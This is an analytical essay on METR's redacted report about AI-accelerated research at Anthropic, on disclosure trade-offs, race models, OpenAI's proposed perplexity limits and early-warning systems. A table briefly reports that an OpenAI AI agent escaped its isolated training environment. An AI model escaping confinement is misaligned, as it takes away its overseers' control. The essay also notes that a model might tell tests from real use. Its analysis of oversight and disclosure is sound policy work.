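Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff used emoji to estimate how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The average estimate in October was about 12 times.

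METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, a researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for it to run. If AI speeds up part of the research process by 12 times and leaves a share *f* of it unchanged, the whole process becomes 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/12) times as fast. For the overall pace to double, *f* would have to be about 45%. The pace could then never exceed 2.2 times the original, however much AI sped up the rest, because the unchanged 45% would take as long as before.

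METR reached a very different conclusion, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It may be right, since the poll figure may be far too high, or Anthropic may be able to automate the slow parts as well. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Whether progress is about to level off or speed up again is probably the most important question in the report, and readers have to take METR's word for the answer.

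### What the public received

The report opens with a redaction statement. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative for them. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR says the table or notes in the text cover every redaction important to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

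This redaction statement is much better than the one in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* in May. Readers can see which conclusions the public evidence supports well and which depend on METR's judgement. They can also ask for specific missing items, which is difficult when they don't know what an evaluator saw.

However, a good redaction statement can't replace the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about them. Readers would have to trust METR to report even a single clear measurement honestly, but here they also have to trust it to interpret ambiguous evidence well, though its own team was not unanimous. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

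### Anthropic's own risk reports

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic twice about how to interpret evidence on this subject. Anthropic's risk reports assess the dangers of its models, including the danger that AI could make AI research move faster than people can control. Its February 2026 report concluded that this risk was low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. According to an updated version of the review, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff about what the model could do. METR criticised the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

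Sixteen people is a very small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all 16 had given the same answer, the survey couldn't have ruled out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that 17% of the staff disagreed. The staff who disagreed may be the ones who have learned to use the model best.

METR's other main criticism, which turned out to be more important, was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR concluded that something like this was happening. The published criticism was useful because readers could see the weakness in Anthropic's reasoning without secret data.

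The second disagreement was about the August risk report. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, as Benzinga reported at the time in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read a private version that was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, though a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

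Anthropic's public statement was accurate, because 1.97 is less than 2, but misleading, because the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A company that discloses only whether its estimate is above or below a threshold will tend to give this kind of false reassurance whenever the estimate is close to the threshold. Publishing the estimate with its range would avoid the problem, and in this case would have given rivals little they couldn't guess from "not yet by a factor of 2".

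METR published a second document on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two findings are consistent because an early-warning threshold is meant to draw attention to a danger before it becomes serious.

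Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not speaking for it, went further. She wrote that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of the main report and the company's safety policy. Her judgement covers both July and October. Others could disagree, because the policy's terms are open to interpretation.

The public learned of METR's doubts 113 days after 15 July. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months. An early warning loses much of its value if outsiders hear about it only after the next generation of models is in use. METR could hardly have published much sooner, because it didn't start work until 12 August. It would be faster for the company to announce promptly that its evidence was close to the threshold, and for the evaluator to check the details afterwards.

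### The case for showing the evidence

In September, while her colleagues were still studying Anthropic, Cotra had argued that outside evaluators should aim for evidence transparency, which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions so that other scientists can form their own views. Those scientists would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

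Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the field first needs much more concrete evidence, and that auditing can come later, once there are standards to audit against. Governments and companies talk about having outsiders "verify" that AI is safe, but she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether people might lose control of it, and that companies' claims about this are mostly too vague to prove or disprove.

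She expects three benefits. Companies would learn how their competitors handle safety problems, in enough detail to try the same methods. They mostly can't share these details privately, for legal and social reasons, so publication is the main way they learn from one another. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving quickly, could take part in setting standards. Finally, outsiders could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator and publish only its verdict.

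The third benefit is the most relevant to METR's November report. METR has a good reputation, and its conclusions did little to make Anthropic look safe. But the habit of accepting conclusions without evidence would be dangerous even if METR had got everything right, because another evaluator could publish an equally redacted report with a reassuring conclusion, and readers would have no good way to tell whether its investigation was careful.

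Cotra accepts that complete transparency is impossible, because evaluators have limited time and companies have intellectual property to protect. Her example of a good compromise is METR's August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She thought a careful reader could interpret the published evidence about as well as she could, which isn't true of the report on Anthropic.

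Cotra's argument has a weakness when applied to research speed. Competitors can become safer by learning how a company monitors its models, but evidence about why the company's research has doubled in speed could help them double theirs. The first benefit she describes and Anthropic's reason for redaction both depend on competitors reading the report closely and learning from it.

### Anthropic's reason for withholding it

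Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to an Associated Press report relayed by Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that outsiders would find it harder to verify METR's work. But he said the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research.

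METR recorded this explanation without endorsing it. It is plausible for some of the material, but a company that didn't care about a race would also want to keep the same secrets. Without seeing the redacted passages, readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic let it see. Some items would probably help a rival more than others. The table below roughly compares how much disclosing each item would help competitors with how much readers would lose if it were redacted. Pretraining is the first stage of training, on a very large amount of text, and reinforcement learning is a later stage that rewards successful attempts at tasks.

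| Evidence METR saw | What a rival might learn | What readers could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in each area of training | Where Anthropic expects the next gains | Whether METR was right to rule out computing power as the cause |
| Measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning | How well Anthropic's methods work | Whether progress is as fast outside benchmarks |
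| Forecasts for a future model | When to expect a stronger competitor | How soon the pace might rise again |
| Analyses of how much AI speeds up research | Which work to automate first | Whether AI really caused about 80% of the acceleration |
| Interviews with staff | Little, if the examples are general | Whether researchers agree about the causes |

Anthropic's case for redaction is strongest for the first two rows. A rival that knew what the leading company was using its computing power for could avoid months of failed experiments. The case is weaker for estimates of speed that don't reveal how the company achieved it. An evaluator could often publish these estimates as ratios, for example by setting October 2025 to 100, without disclosing absolute amounts.

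The headline rate was also largely public by November. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system card for an earlier Haiku model had already implied that the company's progress was about 1.7 times as fast as before, and another system card had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. Competitors could have worked out from these publications that AI was helping Anthropic a great deal. Withholding the methods is therefore easier to defend than withholding further evidence that the acceleration is real.

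A second evaluator could read the full text and publish a short statement on whether it agreed with METR's interpretation, which would give readers another check without revealing more to rivals. This would be especially useful here because METR's doubts are about interpretation, and a second opinion is the normal remedy for such doubts. Anthropic already works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, so it wouldn't necessarily have to trust a new organisation.

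The redactions could also expire. Details of how a company trained a model in October 2026 will be much less useful to a competitor a year later, particularly if everyone is moving twice as fast. Anthropic could agree to review each redaction after six or twelve months and explain any that it wanted to keep. The evidence would come too late to serve as a warning, but researchers could check whether METR had interpreted it correctly and judge how far to trust METR's next redacted report.

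### Calls for a subpoena

Kelsey Piper, writing in The Argument, called for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would legally require the company to hand over information. Mowshowitz supported the idea, but he also praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and was willing to accept the redactions if there would otherwise have been no report.

Voluntary access leaves the company in control, and a subpoena would solve that problem. Legislators could read the analysis of bottlenecks before deciding whether to regulate research done by AI, without having to publish the analysis. They could also request material that Anthropic had declined to give METR.

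The main objection to Congress asking for Anthropic's evidence is that it could punish Anthropic for cooperating, since Congress would be asking because Anthropic let METR in and METR reported that the evidence existed. Other developers may be accelerating just as fast, and they would learn that it was safer to keep evaluators out. Congress could avoid this by sending the same questions to every leading developer. That would also produce better evidence, since METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers doesn't show whether Anthropic is unusual.

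### The British committee's letters

The British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee first asked Anthropic for the full report and the basis for the redactions in a letter from its chair, Liam Byrne, on 27 November.

On 4 December, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the omitted material. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious, but that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The letter gave no date for releasing anything.

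White also pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to slow down. That week, Amodei had proposed principles for AI safety laws, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. This makes the refusal harder to defend, because a legislature setting such a limit would need to know how fast AI is already improving itself and how to measure it, and some of the best evidence on both is in the passages Anthropic removed.

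Byrne replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee responsible for scrutinising AI. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

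The last point is a little unfair, because a company that sincerely wanted to slow the race would also avoid teaching its rivals to go faster. But Byrne is right about the main issue. The risk of accelerating competitors is a reason to keep the details from them, and White's letter doesn't explain why a confidential copy would reach them. Anthropic could reply that politicians and their staff sometimes leak. It could reduce the risk of leaks by letting a few members read a paper copy under supervision, or by asking AISI, which already handles companies' secrets, to read the report and brief the committee.

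A briefing would not be as good as the document, because the committee would be relying on AISI's judgement of METR's judgement. But it would give the committee a second opinion on whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions, and nobody outside METR and Anthropic has publicly given one. Byrne asked for the confidential copy by Friday 11 December 2026, and that deadline had not passed as of 5 December.

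## Whether news of a jump makes rival developers hurry

Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence because it might help competitors speed up their research. Competitors might copy Anthropic's methods, or they might learn how far behind they are and cut corners to catch up. Game theorists have mostly studied the second possibility.

### A race in which precautions cost time

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between *n* teams to build the first extremely powerful AI. Four other quantities describe the race:

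- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
- Safety, *s*, is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

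Each team's score is its capability *c* minus its level of precautions *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. The result depends on what the teams know.

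If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, they all choose the same level of safety, *s*. Suppose one team takes slightly fewer precautions. Its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs a greater risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if µ/(*en*) is more than 1.

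A team that knows only its own capability chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

When every team's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader's safety equals that gap divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team has nothing to gain by taking more risks to compete.

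For example, suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2. The leader has a capability of 1.6 and its rival 1.4. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. If both capabilities become public, the leader sees that the gap is only 0.2, so it cuts its safety to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. But if the rival's capability were 0.4, the leader would see a gap of 1.2 and choose complete safety, so making the capabilities public would cut the risk from 20% to zero.

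The table averages over all the capabilities that the teams might have.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues emphasise the first row, in which more information increases the danger. In the second row, the rivals are less hostile, capability matters less, and making capabilities public reduces the risk. In the third, making them public has almost no effect, because five hostile teams take large risks whatever they know about one another. The third row may be the most relevant, because there are about five leading AI developers.

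An evaluator can make little use of the finding that complete ignorance is safest, because developers know their own results and can test their rivals' public models. The realistic choice is therefore between the last two columns.

### Adding luck

In this race, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two countries. A country's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is its score minus the other's and *m* is called decisiveness. When decisiveness is low, the weaker country often wins by chance.

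Reducing safety is much more tempting when the race is more decisive, meaning *m* is higher. If two countries are equally capable and one reduces its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% when *m* is 1, to 65% when *m* is 6, and to 88% when *m* is 20.

Publicity then makes rivals compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut back drastically on safety if they discover they are close. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the second effect is stronger only when *m* is above 6. Below that, public information is safer than private, because close rivals gain too little from reducing safety to justify the danger.

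They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4, while it had 40. Credible information might have prevented that race. The public launch of Sputnik instead sped up a race by revealing that the two countries were close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases show how the theory could work, but they don't test it, because nobody knows what the United States would have done with different information.

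It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest simulated attack within weeks, so a small lead has not yet secured a lasting win. But if AI soon does most AI research, a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. A report that research is accelerating may therefore change what developers believe about *m* as well as what they know about one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both sides already know *m*, but warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress could make a race more dangerous.

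### The assumptions behind these results

Both papers assume a single prize, which makes losing very bad, but an AI company that comes second can still have a large and profitable business. If developers expect that, enmity is low and publicity is less dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related analysis of great-power competition, also finds that hostility matters. When rivals are only moderately adversarial, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

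The papers also assume that every precaution slows a team down. Some do, such as a month of extra testing before release, but others help a company win customers who wouldn't buy an unreliable product. The company might keep those precautions even in a close race.

In models of a technology race, usually only the winner's precautions affect safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter, because each side bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness. Their version fits AI better, since every leading developer runs powerful systems long before anyone has won.

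For an evaluator, the most important omission from these models is everyone outside the race. The models include no hospital that could strengthen its defences after a warning and no government that could respond by regulating the teams. Publishing a result can therefore do good in the models only by changing the developers' behaviour. The models can help estimate one harm of disclosure, but they can't show whether an evaluator should publish.

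### Christiano's case for sharing

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began as an evaluation team, argued that sharing information about what language models can do significantly reduces risk, even if it also attracts investment. He meant test results, the tests themselves, descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses, and small improvements in AI agent design that are hard to separate from the results. The evaluation team had just published an account of its work on GPT-4 and Claude without transcripts or details of the agents, and he thought it should eventually share considerably more.

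He wrote that developers who underestimate their own models will spend too little on security and other precautions. Even cautious developers can make this mistake, for instance by assuming that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent, and his "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

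He thought that harm was small for several reasons. Published results mostly informed outsiders, because the people pushing hardest for progress already knew roughly what models could do. Those people were also running short of chips and trained researchers, and more enthusiasm could not quickly fix either shortage. Many ideas would also have spread anyway. For example, within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently discovered that it did better when it reasoned step by step.

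He also argued that faster progress now can slow progress later, because developers use up the easy improvements sooner. He guessed that speeding up AI agents by one day now would delay later progress by about half a day, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.9 days. He thought a day would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, since researchers would have better evidence to study and governments would be paying attention. The half day gained later is then worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 day now, which cancels the day lost. At the ends of his range, the result is a net loss of 1 day or a net gain of 0.8 days.

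Two of these arguments are weaker for a capability jump in 2026. Developers may know what public models can do, but they don't know about a sudden improvement in a rival's unreleased model, so an evaluator's report could tell them a lot. The later period when Christiano expects time to be more valuable may also have already begun. If AI is speeding up its own development, a day lost now could matter more than a day gained later.

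His case for informing outsiders is stronger now. In 2023 anyone could try the best models, but in 2026 outsiders can't learn about a model that a company uses only internally unless someone tells them. This is a good reason to tell the public that a jump has occurred, but a much weaker reason to publish the method behind it.

### News and instructions

Learning that something is possible changes how hard people try to do it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that by 1942 the British and American governments were much more certain that a bomb was feasible, and the United States greatly increased its spending.

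Instructions change how much people achieve with the same effort. Soviet spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas show why the difference matters. Suppose two hostile teams (*e* = 1) have publicly known capabilities of 1.6 and 0.8. The gap is 0.8, so the leader runs a 20% risk of disaster. If a leaked training method raises the second team's capability to 1.4, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. Under the same assumptions, news about who is ahead would not change the risk, because both teams already know.

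Some findings fall between a score and an explanation of it. When METR reported that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, it let rivals rule out one possible cause. That helps them much less than a description of what Anthropic did would. A score usually wouldn't help a rival choose its next experiment, but an explanation of the score might, so an evaluator could check each sentence of a report for that kind of help.

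### What rivals did in 2026

Since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and METR published its report on 5 November, other developers have released new models, restricted some and briefly stopped work on others. The table lists the main events and likely reasons for them other than news of a jump.

| When | What happened | Another likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| By May | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 | SecureBio was already testing a version in April |
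| May | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to US government testing before release | The government wanted access |
| June | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group first | The model had dangerous abilities of its own |
| August | OpenAI warned that its unreleased Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities | OpenAI's own test results |
| September | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | An AI agent had escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was training it |
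| By 22 November | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra | Development must have started well before METR's report |
| 22 November | OpenAI published internal measurements of its progress | OpenAI wanted shared safety measures |

Rivals kept releasing models, but this is poor evidence that the news made them hurry, because at least one of them would probably have released a model soon after the announcement anyway. If four rivals each release a model every eight weeks, on schedules unrelated to one another, a given rival has a 50% chance of releasing one in the four weeks after any particular announcement. The chance that at least one of the four does is 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%.

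OpenAI's progress appears to have sped up about two months before the Mythos announcement, but someone who compared its progress before and after the announcement could easily have credited the news with a dramatic effect. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's own figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They found that it had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025, with an estimated turning point in February. The exact date is uncertain because OpenAI published figures for only 13 models. Cotra and colleagues plotted models by release date, so the work behind the improvement must have begun earlier still.

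News of a jump can affect a rival's release date even if it comes too late to affect training. OpenAI might have shortened its testing of GPT-5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra to keep up with Anthropic, and outsiders could not easily tell. Evaluators could investigate this by asking developers for their planned release dates and testing periods, then checking for changes, including delays, after a rival's result became public.

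Developers don't always speed up when they are behind. OpenAI paused in September even though it knew by then how capable Anthropic's models were. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). This is the company's own account, and it had an obvious reason of its own to stop.

### Evidence of speed as an argument for slowing down

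Developers also used evidence of rapid progress to argue for restraint. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Anthropic had weighed the same considerations differently when it redacted METR's report. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

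Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, expanded on this in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. Developers would need evidence of adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

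Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He said he was "responding in kind" and was eager to work on shared measures. The effect was more disclosure, and this is the clearest case of one company's disclosure affecting another because Kaplan gave the reason himself.

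The charts Anthropic published that day included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to a Chinese news article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest that Anthropic had released. Sam McCandlish, who had defended the redactions in METR's report, added that the company had trained most of this year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 calculations each. On the same day, Anthropic refused to show a British parliamentary committee the full METR report. The redacted passages may contain more useful secrets than the charts do. But Anthropic had evidently decided that rivals could see some measurements from pretraining, a kind of evidence METR had relied on, so it is reasonable to ask which redactions the company still needs.

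There is no good evidence that METR's report caused any of these proposals. Anthropic's chief executive had already called in September for companies to slow down. Proposals are also not the same as restraint, and Anthropic's new internal model shows that development has continued.

Still, the case for publicity changes if developers can make agreements. Suppose two equally capable teams know each other's capabilities, with *e* = 1. In Armstrong and colleagues' equilibrium, neither takes any precautions, so disaster is certain and both get a payoff of 0. If they agreed on complete safety, each would win half the time and could expect 0.5. But a team that secretly took very slightly fewer precautions would win every time and get almost 1. Each would want to cheat, so the agreement could last only if they could check on each other's precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements out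 of their analysis but note that, where agreements are possible, information can make everyone better off because each side can respond to what the other does.

### Objections to the proposed measure

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next token, and the loss is its logarithm. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.7 means a perplexity of about 2.01, and a loss of 0.68 means about 1.97.

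These small differences matter because Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" somewhere between those two values. According to Cotra and colleagues, OpenAI's loss is now falling by about 0.156 a year, compared with 0.022 before. A developer would have taken 11 months to cross that range at the old rate but would take less than seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to agree on a limit after someone reaches it.

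A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power. If companies are learning to build better models with the same computing power, a limit on computing power will miss much of that progress, while a limit on loss will catch whatever improves pretraining. But critics have found several problems with limiting loss, some of which Pachocki acknowledged himself.

The first is comparing companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59. That gap is about nine times Pachocki's whole range, although neither model is better.

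Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, but only if everyone used the same text. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code. An outside evaluator could keep a secret collection of text and test every company's models on it, if the companies gave the evaluator access to the models as they were after pretraining.

Loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. An evaluator who looked only at loss would have missed that jump. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training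 methods, then improve very quickly once the limit rose.

A limit on pre-training perplexity would also be easy to cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model could surely be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If such a model gave a probability of one in a billion to each correct token containing a Z, its loss on each of those tokens would be about 20.7. One such token in every thousand would raise the average loss by about 0.02, the full width of Pachocki's range. A company could therefore comply with a limit by giving its model a trivial weakness.

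Larsen and colleagues nevertheless think a limit on perplexity would be better than none, though worse than other ways of slowing development. They prefer it to a rule that only requires each company to argue that its model is safe, because a number is harder to manipulate than an argument. Adding outside tests of what finished models can do would cover some of what the limit misses.

A common limit could also make the race more dangerous than before if the agreement later collapsed. Companies behind the leader could keep improving until they all reached the limit, and Armstrong and colleagues' formulas predict the least caution when rivals are equally capable. Enforcement is therefore essential, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

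## Telling governments first: the early-warning proposal and the laws

A government could check whether developers keep to a common limit. It could also use news of a jump more directly, by warning the people who run hospitals and water systems before attackers have a similar model.

In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) proposed that the US Congress create an office to receive warnings about jumps in AI capability. They adapted the idea from coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a software bug usually knows which vendor can fix it, but a jump in capability may need to be reported to a dozen agencies and companies, and the person who finds it is unlikely to know whom to call.

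### Following one report through the system

Under the proposal, finders discover a dangerous capability, a coordinator collects and sorts their reports, and defenders act on them. A finder can be a developer's own staff, an outside evaluator such as METR, a government tester or an independent researcher. Defenders include security agencies, AI developers, cloud companies and firms that make DNA to order.

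Suppose an outside evaluator finds that an unreleased model can take over a simulated water company's network in 6 of 10 attempts, when the previous model failed all 10. The evaluator spends a week checking the result and then tells the developer. If the law required developers to report such findings, the developer would file the report. Otherwise, the evaluator could go to the coordinator itself.

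The report would include:

- the names of the developer and evaluator, and the exact model
- how sensitive the information is
- the dangerous-capability tests on the model and their results
- the safeguards in place or planned
- how much computing power the developer used for training, and where

The report would leave out the model's architecture, training data, training techniques and fine-tuning techniques, because a thief could use them to build a competing system. But if the evaluator had to fine-tune the model to get six successes, government experts couldn't reproduce the result from the report, so the evaluator would have to demonstrate it to them in person. Developers may also object to the last item on the list, since Anthropic treats some details of its computing power as commercially sensitive.

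The coordinator first checks the category, because a hacking result and a biology result go to different agencies. Reports from established evaluators can go to the front of the queue. The proposal recommends judging urgency by adapting a method that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses for software flaws. Staff answer a few questions, such as how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how badly the public would suffer. The answers determine the instruction, which ranges from "Track" for minor problems to "Act" for the most serious. An attack that works on a water company more than half the time seems to call for "Act", but staff might choose something milder if nobody was defending the simulated network.

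The coordinator would then send the report to a working group, led by CISA for cyber attacks and by the health department for biological weapons. The Environmental Protection Agency would probably join in this case, because it oversees the security of water systems. If the group thought hundreds of people could die, it would alert the President and the National Security Council.

CISA tries to reproduce the result. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, since anyone who copied them would have the capability too. The government can also test similar models from other companies. Finally, the agencies and the developer use the model to look for flaws in water companies' software and get them fixed. Anthropic's Project Glasswing did much the same privately, with partners Anthropic chose.

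If the coordinator took three days and CISA took two weeks, the warning could reach water companies on day 24. If a rival was 128 days behind, as in the earlier embargo example, that would leave 104 days for repairs. In the proposal's cyber example, a hostile state builds a similar model a year later and achieves very little with it. This optimistic outcome depends on a longer head start and on small utilities installing the patches.

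The office would cost about $8 million a year and have 15 staff to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. At the upper end, each staff member would handle more than one report a week, which is manageable if most are minor.

It is less clear whether the coordinator should tell rival developers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving only governments the details of how a developer trains its models, but sharing evidence of dangerous capabilities with independent experts and with every developer that contributes its own reports. A rival could then check its own model for the same ability, but it would also learn that it was behind and might hurry to catch up. The coordinator could reduce this risk by asking all the leading developers to run the same test without naming the company whose model prompted the request, although with about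 five companies to choose from, some would guess correctly.

A system like this is also better at catching jumps than steady progress. Models' scores on SecureBio's virology test rose gradually for more than two years, and perhaps no single result would have seemed urgent enough to report. Kraprayoon and colleagues accept this limitation for a small first version, which they compare to a fire alarm. They would add continuous monitoring if there were stronger evidence of danger.

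### What exists in 2026

The proposal relied on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the Commerce Department. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn this requirement, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The table shows what has happened to the main parts of the proposal.

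| Part of the system | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federal duty on developers to report dangerous capabilities | Ended with the executive order |
| Government testers | Still working, under voluntary agreements with developers |
| One office that accepts reports from any finder | None that the public knows of |
| Channels to defenders | Fairly developed for cyber attacks, much weaker for biology |
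| Federal protection for evaluators who report | Only in proposed legislation |

The proposal recommended that Congress fund the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025 (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*). In October 2026, the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force, which could take on the coordinator's job but has not published a procedure for outside evaluators.

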